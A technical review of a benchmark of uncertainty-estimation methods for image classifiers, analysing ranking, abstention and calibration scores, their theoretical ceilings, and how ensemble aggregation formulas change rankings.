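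The nineteen methods include temperature scaling and the cross-entropy baseline. DUQ had memory and stability problems on ImageNet, so the ImageNet results cover the other eighteen. A second set of experiments, on CIFAR-10, covers all nineteen and uses a Wide ResNet trained from scratch.

The study has thirteen tasks, each with its own score. Seven concern whether the network's predictions are right: correctness AUROC, ECE, AUAC, two versions of AUAC that adjust for accuracy, and a Brier score and a log score for forecasts of correctness. Four compare the network's outputs with labels from several human annotators. The last two are detecting corrupted images and plain accuracy.

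### Methods that produce many predictions

Twelve of the methods produce a second-order prediction, usually by generating a set of probability vectors for each image. The network's answer is then the most probable class in their average,

$$\bar{\pi}(x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \pi^{(m)}(x),$$

where $\pi^{(m)}(x)$ is the $m$-th probability vector for image $x$. The methods differ in where the $M$ vectors come from.

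A deep ensemble gets several predictions from its member networks, five in this study. A shallow ensemble approximates this with less computation by using one backbone with several output layers, so a single pass yields several predictions. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout gets them by running a single network repeatedly.

Laplace and SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) treat the network's weights as uncertain. Both describe that uncertainty with a Gaussian distribution and make predictions with weights drawn from it. The Laplace approximation centres the Gaussian on the trained weights $\hat{\theta}$ and takes its spread from the curvature of the training loss:

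$$\theta \sim \mathcal{N}(\hat{\theta}, H^{-1}),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. If the loss rises steeply when a weight moves, the data determine that weight closely, and the draws stay near its trained value. For a single weight, a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and a curvature of 4 gives 0.5. Mucsányi and colleagues applied this only to the last layer. SWAG doesn't need the curvature. It continues training for a while, saves copies of the weights at regular intervals and fits the Gaussian to those copies. They drew 30 sets of weights from it for each evaluation.

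SNGP (spectral-normalized Gaussian process) replaces the network's last layer with one whose logits have a variance that depends on the training data. If $\phi(x)$ is a vector of features that the network computes from the image, and $\Phi$ stacks those vectors for the training images, the variance is

$$v(x) = \phi(x)^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi + I)^{-1} \phi(x).$$

Suppose there are two features and 99 training images, all with features (1, 0). A new image with features (1, 0) gets a variance of 0.01, while one with features (0, 1) gets a variance of 1. Unusual images get a higher variance only if their features are also unusual. To keep distances between features in line with distances between images, SNGP uses spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can stretch differences between its inputs. The study also includes a version without spectral normalization, labelled GP.

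Heteroscedastic classifiers (HET) predict how noisy the logits are for each image. The network outputs a Gaussian distribution over logits, and the method draws samples from it, applies the softmax to each and averages the results. An ambiguous image can thus get a wider distribution than a clear one. HET-XL adds the noise one layer earlier, which makes the method easier to use with many classes. HetClassNN combines noisy logits with MC dropout.

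### Evidential networks

The remaining two of the twelve, evidential deep learning (EDL) and the posterior network (PostNet), directly output the parameters of a second-order distribution. For each class $c$, the network produces a positive amount of evidence $\alpha_c$, which acts like a count of examples seen. Adding 1 to each $\alpha_c$ gives the parameters $\beta_c = \alpha_c + 1$ of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over probability vectors. With $S = \sum_c \beta_c$, the average probability of class $c$ is $\beta_c / S$, and one possible uncertainty score is the number of classes divided by $S$. Here are three cases with three classes.

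| Evidence for each class | Average probabilities | Classes divided by $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 9, 9, 9 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 27, 0, 0 | 0.93, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.10 |

The first two cases have the same average probabilities, but the network has no evidence in the first and plenty of conflicting evidence in the second. An ordinary softmax output could not distinguish them.

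EDL computes the evidence from the logits. Its training loss concentrates the distribution on the correct class and penalizes evidence for the others. At its original strength, the penalty prevented learning on ImageNet because its size depends on the number of classes. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore cut its maximum weight from 1 to 0.001. The 1 added for each class also has more effect when there are many classes. Giving one class an average probability of 0.9 takes 17 units of evidence for that class when there are three classes, and 8,990 when there are 1,000.

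PostNet instead estimates how densely each class's training images are packed around the new image in feature space, and multiplies that density by the number of training images in the class. An image far from all the training images should therefore get little evidence for any class.

### Methods that produce one score

Loss prediction and correctness prediction each add a small extra output to the network. In loss prediction, this output learns to predict the network's log loss on each image. In correctness prediction, it learns to predict the probability that the chosen class is right. Both outputs learn from the training images, alongside the classifier.

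Three methods measure distance in feature space. The Mahalanobis method computes the average features $\mu_c$ of each class and scores a new image by its distance to the nearest class,

$$D(x) = \min_c \, (f(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x) - \mu_c),$$

where $f(x)$ are the image's features and $\Sigma$ records how much features vary within a class. For independent features, a deviation of 2 counts as 1 if the standard deviation is 2, but as 16 if it is 0.5. The method repeats this at several layers, after altering each image slightly to sharpen the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar images. A small classifier, fitted on an even mix of normal and corrupted images, then combines the results. No other method in the study learns from corrupted images in this way.

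Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) uses a similar distance at only one layer, with spectral normalization and no altered images. It also takes a second score from a temperature-scaled softmax. Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) learns a centre for each class and uses the distance to the nearest centre as its uncertainty.

To apply the temperature scaling that Guo and colleagues described, Mucsányi and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.1 to 10.1 in steps of 0.1 and kept the one with the lowest log loss on validation images.

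### Results on ImageNet

The table ranks each method on the uncorrupted ImageNet test images, with 1 as the best. The last column gives the average time per batch. These times are rough, and HET was presumably faster than the baseline only because of noise, but the methods that need more computation were consistently slower.

| Method | Correctness AUROC | AUAC | ECE | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
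| EDL | 1 | 11 | 10 | 0.08 |
| PostNet | 2 | 13 | 9 | 0.08 |
| Deep ensemble | 3 | 1 | 6 | 0.48 |
| HetClassNN | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.29 |
| MC dropout | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2.12 |
| GP | 6 | 8 | 16 | 0.08 |
| HET | 7 | 4 | 12 | 0.05 |
| SNGP | 8 | 10 | 13 | 0.09 |
| HET-XL | 9 | 5 | 11 | 0.06 |
| Cross-entropy baseline | 10 | 6 | 14 | 0.06 |
| Laplace | 11 | 7 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Temperature scaling | 12 | 9 | 7 | 0.08 |
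| DDU | 13 | 15 | 3 | 2.39 |
| SWAG | 14 | 16 | 5 | 2.96 |
| Correctness prediction | 15 | 12 | 17 | 0.06 |
| Shallow ensemble | 16 | 17 | 8 | 0.07 |
| Loss prediction | 17 | 14 | 18 | 0.06 |
| Mahalanobis | 18 | 18 | 15 | 1.54 |

Most methods came within 0.014 of the baseline in correctness AUROC, which means at most 14 more or fewer correctly ordered pairs in every 1,000. Nine methods ranked above the baseline and eight below it, but ranks exaggerate differences this small. The newer methods did not stand out. HET-XL (2023) did no better than MC dropout (2016) or the deep ensemble (2017).

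A band extending 0.014 on either side of the baseline is about a quarter as wide as the range of AUROC among Galil and colleagues' 523 networks. This is clear evidence that the methods cluster, but not that they have reached a ceiling.

Mahalanobis came last by a wide margin in both ranking tasks, but it wasn't designed for them. Its score indicates whether an image looks corrupted, which does little to separate wrong predictions from correct ones when none of the images are corrupted.

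### Why the evidential networks lost their lead

EDL and PostNet had considerably better correctness AUROC than the other methods but ranked only eleventh and thirteenth in AUAC. Mucsányi and colleagues attribute this difference to the two methods' lower accuracy. They describe a trade-off between accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty scores, and found that EDL and PostNet lost their advantage when required to match the other methods' accuracy.

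AUROC can improve when a network gets worse. In a made-up example, a network classifies 100 images, gets 20 wrong and has a correctness AUROC of 0.85. Its five most uncertain predictions are right. If those five were wrong instead and every uncertainty score stayed the same, AUROC would rise to about 0.93, because the five new mistakes would have higher uncertainty than every remaining correct answer, and five badly ranked correct answers would be gone. AUAC would fall, but only by 0.0015, because the five images enter the curve last.

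Adjusting for accuracy doesn't necessarily remove this effect. One of the study's two adjusted scores takes the area under the method's error-coverage curve and subtracts the area for a perfect ordering. In the example, the method's area rises by 0.0015 and the area for a perfect ordering rises by 0.013, so the worse network gets the better adjusted score. EDL ranked first on both adjusted scores, while PostNet ranked second on one and ninth on the other. Because of this effect, it is hard to tell how much of EDL's lead comes from detecting mistakes better and how much comes from making mistakes that are easy to detect.

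AUAC is the more relevant of the two scores for someone who wants as few wrong answers as possible. Mucsányi and colleagues similarly conclude that a system that detects errors well does not necessarily make fewer of them.

### Abstention

The AUAC scores were mostly close together, and all but Mahalanobis scored above 0.91. Ordering the images at random would have given the baseline only 0.785, so the uncertainty scores are useful for deciding which images to decline. Only five methods beat the baseline: the deep ensemble, HetClassNN, MC dropout, HET and HET-XL.

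Accuracy explains much of the remaining variation in AUAC. Across the methods and three ways of turning their outputs into confidence, AUAC had a correlation of 0.82 with accuracy and only 0.36 with correctness AUROC. Averaging several networks usually makes predictions more accurate, so the deep ensemble may have ranked first as much because of higher accuracy as because of better uncertainty estimates. Most of the methods also started from the same trained weights, so it is less surprising that their accuracies, and hence their AUACs, were similar.

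Mucsányi and colleagues call this task saturated, without qualification. They are right in the sense that the methods' scores cluster together. Most of these methods would be little better than softmax confidence for someone who wants a similar ResNet-50 to abstain on difficult images.

### Calibration

The methods differed much more in ECE. Laplace and temperature scaling placed just below the baseline in correctness AUROC, but their ECE was much lower than the baseline's, which was the fifth worst of the eighteen. Across the methods, ranking quality and calibration quality were almost uncorrelated (0.09).

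Mucsányi and colleagues point out that Laplace and temperature scaling both use validation data to become better calibrated. That can't fully explain the results, because HetClassNN, MC dropout, SWAG and the deep ensemble also had lower ECE than temperature scaling, and none of them requires validation data for its uncertainty estimates. All four average over several predictions, which lowers confidence where the predictions disagree and so reduces ECE in an overconfident network.

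The tuning procedure may have widened the gaps in ECE. The search chose each method's settings for correctness AUROC, so a method without its own calibration step was well calibrated only by luck. A user could add temperature scaling to many of the methods that did badly. The spread in ECE therefore partly reflects which methods already include a calibration step, and it would probably shrink if they all did.

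Correctness prediction and loss prediction were the worst calibrated. Both train extra outputs on the training images, which the network usually classifies correctly more often than new ones. This may have made their predictions too optimistic. The calibration score for loss prediction is also hard to interpret, because a predicted loss isn't a probability.

The methods' ECE scores do not cluster, so the claim that calibration is saturated can only mean that the best methods have an ECE close to zero, not that every method on the list does. The cross-entropy baseline was good enough for ranking but a poor choice for anyone who needed accurate probabilities.

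The log score for forecasts of correctness, which rewards both ranking and calibration, supports this because it separates methods that look similar in AUROC. Most methods beat the baseline on it, with EDL first and HetClassNN second. Each network is scored on predicting its own mistakes, so EDL may again have had an easier task.

### CIFAR-10

The evidence for a ceiling is stronger on CIFAR-10, where the best methods had a correctness AUROC of about 0.95. Most methods were within 0.02 of the baseline, a slightly wider band than on ImageNet. Methods that use more compute to average many predictions still tended to do better than those that use less. On most of the thirteen tasks, the methods also ranked considerably differently than they did on ImageNet.

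### Tasks that are not saturated

Mucsányi and colleagues contrast these results with the harder problem of identifying the source of uncertainty. They tested estimates of aleatoric uncertainty on a version of ImageNet with labels from several annotators per image. When annotators disagree about an image, it is probably ambiguous, so a good estimate should be higher when they disagree more. For almost every method, the best score had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 with the amount of disagreement.

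That is also a narrow band, yet they describe this task as far from saturated because scores improve steadily from one method to the next. This suggests that more improvement is possible. They acknowledge that nobody knows the highest achievable correlation, except that it is below 1 because many images are tied at zero disagreement. So they treat similar scores as saturation in one task and as room for progress in another. Their judgement about human disagreement seems reasonable, since 0.46 is a modest correlation. But it means similar scores alone are not enough to tell whether the ranking tasks have reached a limit.

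The methods did worse at separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The usual formula takes the disagreement among the individual predictions as epistemic uncertainty and their average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods with second-order predictions. Images high in one therefore tended to be high in the other, which suggests that the two parts largely measure the same thing.

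Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are relatively rare in ImageNet and networks therefore know less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found that the baseline's and Mahalanobis's scores had a correlation of only 0.15, so estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty can be far more independent than the formula makes them. Valdenegro-Toro and Mori had reported a related problem in 2022 in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*. Learning one kind of uncertainty affected the estimate of the other, and some methods produced no epistemic uncertainty at all.

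A method can therefore be good at predicting that an answer is wrong without indicating why. This is enough for a system that only needs to pass difficult cases to a person. A developer deciding which new images to label also needs to know the source of the uncertainty, because more data helps with epistemic uncertainty but not with ambiguous photographs.

### What "ready for deployment" rests on

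Mucsányi and colleagues write that "the top performers are ready for deployment" but do not list them. The best method depended on the task, with EDL first for correctness AUROC, the deep ensemble for AUAC and Laplace for ECE. Only the deep ensemble, HetClassNN and MC dropout were in the top six on all three, and they took about 8, 37 and 35 times as long per batch as the baseline. Temperature scaling is only slightly worse on correctness AUROC and AUAC, has a much lower ECE than the baseline and adds almost no computation, so for many users it would be the more sensible choice.

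The results are also limited in scope, because both datasets are for image classification and the networks had finished training on plenty of data. Mucsányi and colleagues mention both points and suggest that networks trained on little data might behave differently. They also tested the methods on artificially corrupted images, with encouraging results on ImageNet and discouraging ones on CIFAR-10. They advise practitioners to define the task precisely and test methods in the domain where they will be used, which is more cautious than their statement about deployment.

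More fundamentally, the experiments set no standard that a system had to meet, such as a maximum error rate at a given coverage. An AUAC above 0.91 isn't such a standard, because AUAC averages over every level of abstention. A network with a higher AUAC can still be the worse choice for a user who needs a particular accuracy, as EfficientNet-V2-XL was.

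## How far the clustered scores lie from the best possible score

On ImageNet, most of the methods that Mucsányi and colleagues tested have AUAC scores within 0.03 of each other, and all but one exceed 0.91. Whether 0.91 is close to a ceiling depends on the best AUAC that a network of the same accuracy could reach. That maximum is below 1 because accuracy at full coverage counts the inputs the network gets wrong.

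### The best possible AUAC

Suppose a network has error rate $r$ and its uncertainty score orders the predictions perfectly, with every correct prediction ahead of every mistake. As coverage $c$ rises from zero, all the accepted predictions are correct until $c$ reaches $1-r$. After that only mistakes remain to be added, so the error rate among accepted predictions is $1 - (1-r)/c$. The area under this error-coverage curve is

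$$\text{AURC}^* = \int_{1-r}^{1} \left(1 - \frac{1-r}{c}\right) dc = r + (1-r)\ln(1-r),$$

and the best possible AUAC is one minus that.

The formula comes from Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*. They checked it on 10,000 CIFAR-100 images with a network whose error rate was about 0.29. The exact area was 0.04802, and the formula gave 0.04800. When the network answered only the half of the images with the highest softmax confidence, about 6% of its answers were wrong, whereas a perfect ordering would have produced no mistakes until coverage reached 71%.

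The cross-entropy baseline on ImageNet has an accuracy of 0.785, so $r = 0.215$ and

$$\text{AURC}^* = 0.215 + 0.785 \ln 0.785 \approx 0.025.$$

The best possible AUAC is therefore about 0.975, and a random ordering would give 0.785, so ordering can add at most 0.190. An AUAC of 0.91 adds 0.125, or about two thirds of the possible gain, and an AUAC of 0.94 would add about 82%. The band of 0.03 between them covers about a sixth of the range that ordering can affect, although it is narrow on a scale from 0 to 1.

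These figures are approximate because the methods differ in accuracy. An AUAC of 0.91 would represent 70% of the possible gain at an accuracy of 0.77, but 62% at 0.80.

Even AUAC scores above 0.99 on CIFAR-10 may leave room for a better ordering. For a hypothetical network with 96% accuracy, a random ordering gives an AUAC of 0.96 and a perfect one gives 0.999. A score of 0.99 is only 0.009 below the maximum, but that gap is about a quarter of the possible improvement over a random ordering.

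### Excess area

Geifman and colleagues proposed subtracting the area for a perfect ordering, so that scores from different problems could be compared. The result is the excess area, or E-AURC:

$$\text{E-AURC} = \text{AURC} - \text{AURC}^*.$$

The best possible E-AURC is zero, but the worst realistic value still depends on accuracy. A random ordering has an AURC equal to the error rate $r$, so its E-AURC is $-(1-r)\ln(1-r)$, which is 0.190 at 78.5% accuracy and 0.039 at 96%. An ImageNet method with 78.5% accuracy and an AUAC of 0.91 has an E-AURC of about 0.065, so it looks worse than a random ordering of the predictions of a network with 96% accuracy.

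Cattelan and Silva avoid this problem by dividing E-AURC by its value for a random ordering. The resulting normalized area is the share of the possible gain that a method misses, about 0.34 for an AUAC of 0.91 on ImageNet.

The choice of adjustment matters in practice. Mucsányi and colleagues reported two accuracy-adjusted scores on ImageNet. E-AURC largely followed AUAC, while the other score had a correlation of 0.98 with correctness AUROC.

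### A perfect ordering needs hindsight

The comparison so far has been with an ordering that places every mistake last. No real method could achieve this ordering if some images are ambiguous, because nobody can know in advance which predictions on those images will match the label.

A network could be certain to be right on half its images and have a 57% chance of being right on each of the others, with no way to tell which of those it will get right. Its accuracy would be 0.785, as on ImageNet. The best it could do is answer the certain half first and then the rest in any order, which gives an AUAC of about 0.934. That would be the true ceiling for this network, although the formula gives a maximum of 0.975. The missing third on ImageNet is therefore an upper limit on the room for improvement, and the real amount could be much smaller.

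### Five sources of the gap

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tried to separate the removable part of the shortfall from the rest. They define the gap $\Delta(c)$ as the accuracy of a perfect ordering at coverage $c$ minus the accuracy the model actually achieves there. The area of this gap over all coverages is E-AURC. They then bound the gap measured on a test set by five terms:

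$$\hat{\Delta}(c) \le \text{Bayes noise} + \text{approximation error} + \text{ranking error} + \text{statistical noise} + \text{slack}.$$

| Term | Meaning | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | The chance that even the most probable class is wrong, averaged over accepted inputs | Repeated or cleaner labels, but only where the labels are at fault |
| Approximation error | The extra chance of error because the network picks a less probable class | A better network |
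| Ranking error | The accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs | A better uncertainty score |
| Statistical noise | Chance variation in a finite test set | More test data |
| Slack | Imperfect training and distribution shift | Better training, or adapting to the new data |

Ranking error has the most direct connection to uncertainty methods. Let $\eta_h(x)$ be the true chance that the network is right on input $x$, let $A_c$ be the inputs it accepts at coverage $c$, and let $A_c^*$ be the same number of inputs with the highest $\eta_h$. Then

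$$\text{ranking error} = \mathbb{E}[\eta_h(X) \mid X \in A_c^*] - \mathbb{E}[\eta_h(X) \mid X \in A_c].$$

In the imaginary example, a random ordering has an accuracy of 0.785 at 50% coverage, whereas the best choice of images has an accuracy of 1, so the ranking error is 0.215. The best ordering has zero ranking error at every coverage, but its accuracy at 78.5% coverage is only 0.844. A perfect ordering made in hindsight, knowing which predictions were correct, would have an accuracy of 1 there, and no uncertainty score could remove this difference.

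Rabanser and Papernot call only Bayes noise irreducible. An uncertainty score that leaves the predictions unchanged can't reduce approximation error either, but this error need not widen the gap to the best possible score. For example, if every image has one unambiguous label, an ideal score would rank all the network's mistakes last.

The bound can fail as written because its two-class formula for approximation error is zero whenever the network predicts class 1, even if class 0 is far more probable. Measuring the shortfall from the more probable class, as in the table, fixes this. The terms also don't sum to the gap. At full coverage, every ordering accepts the same inputs, so the gap is zero, but Bayes noise and approximation error still add up to the whole error rate. The decomposition is useful as a list of causes, but it can't show how much of the missing third on ImageNet comes from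 each.

### What narrowed the gap in experiments

Rabanser and Papernot varied some of these causes one at a time. On an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, adding noise widened the gap and using a more flexible model narrowed it. Accuracy at a given coverage was also lower on the CIFAR images that human labelers disagreed about most.

They then compared four ways of scoring confidence on CIFAR-100, including self-adaptive training, which adjusts the labels of uncertain examples as the network learns, and an ensemble of five networks. A thesis chapter based on the same work gives the full figures (Rabanser, 2025, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*).

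| Method | Small network: E-AURC | ECE | ResNet-18: E-AURC | ECE | WideResNet-50: E-AURC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.086 | 0.142 | 0.033 | 0.052 | 0.031 | 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 | 0.116 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.065 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.030 |

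Temperature scaling nearly eliminated the small network's calibration error but barely changed its E-AURC. The ensembles reduced E-AURC by 16% to 24%, so softmax confidence still had room to improve on this dataset. Some of that reduction may reflect higher accuracy.

The same problem affects their evidence about model size. They tested the 4-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, a Google language model, on two sets of multiple-choice questions and concluded that greater capacity reduces the gap. The last two columns of the table below, calculated from their figures, suggest a different explanation.

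| Questions | Model | Accuracy | E-AURC | E-AURC of a random ordering | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4B | 0.562 | 0.114 | 0.324 | 65% |
| ARC-Challenge | 12B | 0.689 | 0.091 | 0.257 | 65% |
| MMLU | 4B | 0.596 | 0.107 | 0.308 | 65% |
| MMLU | 12B | 0.745 | 0.082 | 0.219 | 63% |

The larger model answered more questions correctly, so ranking its answers by confidence had less room to improve the score. Relative to the largest possible improvement, its confidence ranked the answers no better than the smaller model's did.

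Their result on noisy questions is more convincing. The smaller model's E-AURC on MMLU was 0.018 on the quarter of questions with the most agreement between people and language models, and 0.316 on the quarter with the least. A random ordering has an E-AURC of at most 0.37, whatever the accuracy. The model's confidence therefore achieved at most about 14% of the possible improvement over a random ordering on the low-agreement quarter. Some of those questions may be merely difficult, so this doesn't prove that Bayes noise was the only cause of the high E-AURC.

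In another experiment, Rabanser and Papernot looked for information missing from the confidence scores by training a small network on held-out images to predict a ResNet-18's mistakes from its internal features. On CIFAR-10, the small network's advantage over the ResNet's own confidence barely grew during training, which suggests that the confidence already used most of the available information. On CIFAR-100, the advantage over softmax confidence grew considerably, with or without temperature scaling, but the advantage over the ensemble hardly grew. They measured the advantage in squared error, which depends on calibration as well as ordering, and reported only its change since the first pass through the training data. The results are therefore only suggestive, but they are consistent with little room for improvement on CIFAR-10 and more on harder datasets.

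Geifman and colleagues found unused information in a network's training history. Copies of the network saved partway through training ranked the 5,000 most confident CIFAR-100 predictions better than the final network did, but the final network was best on the 5,000 least confident. Scoring each image with a suitable earlier copy improved on all four methods they tested, including an ensemble, across four image datasets.

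### Why temperature scaling can change the order

Rabanser and Papernot argue that monotone calibration can't narrow the gap to the best possible score, while Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling improved AUROC for most of their 523 networks. Both can be true because temperature scaling isn't always monotone in the confidence, so it can change how a network's predictions rank by confidence.

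A monotone method such as isotonic regression takes the confidence as its input and never gives a higher output to a lower confidence. It can't reverse the order of two inputs, though it can create ties. Temperature scaling instead changes all the logits before the softmax. If $d_j$ is the distance from the largest logit down to the logit of class $j$, the confidence at temperature $T$ is

$$s_T = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j} e^{-d_j/T}},$$

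where the sum covers every class except the predicted one. Two images can have their distances arranged differently, and the temperature then affects their confidences by different amounts.

| Logits | Confidence at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1.9, −10 | 0.525 | 0.512 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 0.576 | 0.452 |

Raising the temperature hardly changes the probabilities for the image with logits 2, 1.9 and −10, because the top two classes are already almost equally likely and the third remains negligible. The other image has two moderately likely alternatives to its top class, and both gain probability as the temperature rises. The order of the two images reverses at a temperature of about 1.3.

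Very low temperatures rank images by the gap between the two largest logits, while very high temperatures rank them by the gap between the largest logit and the average logit. With two classes, the only gap is the one between the two logits, so temperature never changes the order.

In the thesis, Rabanser called the effect of this reordering negligible. The later paper acknowledges small improvements but still argues that swaps are rare, because two images have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. That argument underestimates the effect, because the example pair stays reversed at every temperature above 1.3. Whether a pair swaps depends on whether its crossing point lies between 1 and the fitted temperature.

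How often this happens depends on the network. On CIFAR-100, E-AURC changed by at most 0.001, but an ordinary fitted temperature considerably improved AUROC for EfficientNet-V2-XL, one of the networks that Cattelan and Silva repaired.

### A different average over coverage

Traub and colleagues criticize AURC for weighting confident mistakes heavily, and AUAC and E-AURC share this weighting. On a test set of 10,000 predictions, a mistake on the tenth most confident prediction counts about ten times as much in AURC as a mistake in the middle of the ranking.

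Their alternative, which averages the share of all inputs wrongly accepted, is called the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, or AUGRC. Under AUGRC, the mistake in tenth place counts only twice as much as the one in the middle. For accuracy $a$,

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC})\, a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. The last term is the score for a perfect ordering, and a random ordering scores $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)$. At an accuracy of $a = 0.785$, these are 0.023 and 0.108. A model achieves a share of the possible gain over random ordering equal to $2 \times \text{AUROC} - 1$, whatever its accuracy. The median AUROC among Galil and colleagues' networks, 0.85, therefore gives 70% of that gain, again well short of the perfect ordering that could be made in hindsight.

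For a network with an accuracy of 0.785 and an AUROC of 0.85, the formula implies that improving the ordering enough to raise AUROC by 0.014 lowers AUGRC about as much as raising accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. A method that improves the ordering by that amount but lowers accuracy by a full percentage point therefore makes AUGRC slightly worse.

AUGRC always improves when either accuracy or AUROC rises and the other stays fixed, which isn't true of AURC. Traub and colleagues found an example on CIFAR-10 when they compared Monte Carlo dropout, scored by entropy, with Deep Gamblers, a method that trains a network with an extra output for abstaining. Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and AUROC, but dropout had the better AURC. Only four of Deep Gamblers' 446 mistakes caused the early peaks in its error-coverage curve, and the images behind its most confident mistakes were ambiguous or wrongly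 labelled. Among all thirteen scores, Deep Gamblers rose from eighth under AURC to third under AUGRC, while dropout fell from fifth to seventh.

To check whether such changes depended on the particular test images, they recomputed the rankings on 500 random resamples of those images. The rankings were mostly stable, but methods several places apart could have nearly equal scores. On BREEDS, a regrouped version of ImageNet, dropout with entropy fell from fourth place to ninth, yet its AUGRC was 0.00698, compared with 0.00686 for softmax confidence in fourth place. No method beat softmax confidence in every setting.

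AURC's emphasis on confident mistakes may still suit a user who plans to accept only the most confident predictions, if the test labels are reliable. If the application already fixes the coverage or the acceptable error rate, Traub and colleagues recommend measuring the error rate among accepted predictions at that operating point instead of using any average.

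## How the formula that turns many predictions into one score changes the ranking

AUAC, AUGRC and correctness AUROC all depend on how a method ranks inputs by uncertainty. When a method makes several predictions per input, the formula that combines them into one score, called the aggregator, can change which of two inputs ranks as more uncertain. Mucsányi and colleagues generally reported the best result from up to fourteen aggregators, so their benchmark is partly a comparison of aggregators.

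Changing the formula can affect AUROC as much as changing the method. In Cattelan and Silva's test of VGG16, using entropy instead of the largest probability lowered AUROC by 0.010, while most methods in the ResNet-50 comparison differed from the baseline by no more than 0.014.

### The fourteen aggregators

Let $\pi^{(1)}, \dots, \pi^{(M)}$ be the probability vectors for one input. Many of the aggregators start from the ordinary average of these vectors, $\bar{\pi}$, or from their geometric average, $\tilde{\pi}$. To get the geometric average, one averages the logarithms of the probabilities and then rescales the result to sum to one:

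$$\tilde{\pi}_c = \frac{\exp\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \log \pi^{(m)}_c\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \log \pi^{(m)}_j\right)}.$$

A single member that gives a class almost no probability can pull that class's geometric average close to zero.

Three aggregators use entropy, $\mathbb{H}(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, which is zero for a certain prediction and highest when all classes are equally likely:

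$$\mathbb{H}(\bar{\pi}), \qquad \mathbb{H}(\tilde{\pi}), \qquad \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathbb{H}(\pi^{(m)}).$$

Researchers usually take the entropy of either average as total uncertainty. They take the average of the members' entropies as aleatoric uncertainty, because it is high only when individual members spread their probability across several outcomes.

Another three aggregators replace entropy with one minus the largest probability, computed from $\bar{\pi}$, from $\tilde{\pi}$, or for each member separately and then averaged. They are usually interpreted in the same way as their entropy counterparts. Mucsányi and colleagues treat these three as the only aggregators suitable for ECE and for scoring forecasts of correctness, because both tasks require a probability that the prediction is correct. Methods therefore had fewer aggregators to choose from on the calibration tasks than on the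 ranking tasks.

Four aggregators measure disagreement, which researchers associate with epistemic uncertainty. The best known is mutual information,

$$\mathbb{I} = \mathbb{H}(\bar{\pi}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathbb{H}(\pi^{(m)}),$$

the same difference that separated the two photographs in the cat-and-dog example. Another is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from $\tilde{\pi}$ to each member. The other two take the variance across members of each class's probability, or of its logit, and average it over the classes.

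The Dempster-Shafer value is the score already described for evidential networks, the number of classes divided by the sum of the Dirichlet parameters. Mucsányi and colleagues extend it to other networks by treating each exponentiated logit as an amount of evidence. This is questionable, because adding a constant to every logit changes the evidence without changing the probabilities. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a value of 0.21, while logits of 4, 3 and 2 give 0.04 with the same softmax output. The log loss is also the same for both sets of logits, because it depends only on the probabilities. Logit variance has a similar problem, since two members can produce the same probabilities from different logits.

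That makes eleven formulas. The other three are the entropy of the true label distribution $\pi^*$, its average cross-entropy with the members, and its divergence from the geometric average. Users of a deployed system don't know $\pi^*$ for a new image. When Mucsányi and colleagues need to estimate the entropy of $\pi^*$, they use the members' average entropy, which is already one of the eleven, so users have at most eleven formulas to choose from.

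### Three members, two inputs

Suppose a three-member ensemble predicts one of two classes. For input A, every member gives probabilities of (0.6, 0.4). For input B, two members give (0.95, 0.05) and one gives (0.10, 0.90). The ordinary average is (0.6, 0.4) for A and (0.667, 0.333) for B, so the ensemble predicts the first class for both.

The table gives the nine scores that depend only on the probabilities, with entropies and divergences in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

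| Aggregator | Usual interpretation | Input A | Input B | More uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the average | Total | 0.673 | 0.637 | A |
| Entropy of the geometric average | Total | 0.673 | 0.535 | A |
| Average entropy of the members | Aleatoric | 0.673 | 0.241 | A |
| One minus the largest average probability | Total | 0.400 | 0.333 | A |
| One minus the largest geometric average probability | Total | 0.400 | 0.226 | A |
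| One minus the members' average largest probability | Aleatoric | 0.400 | 0.067 | A |
| Mutual information | Epistemic | 0 | 0.396 | B |
| Average divergence from the geometric average | Epistemic | 0 | 0.545 | B |
| Average variance of the probabilities | Epistemic | 0 | 0.161 | B |

For B, the entropy of the average (0.637) is the sum of the members' average entropy (0.241) and the mutual information (0.396). Most of B's total uncertainty therefore comes from disagreement between the members, while all of A's comes from uncertainty that the members share.

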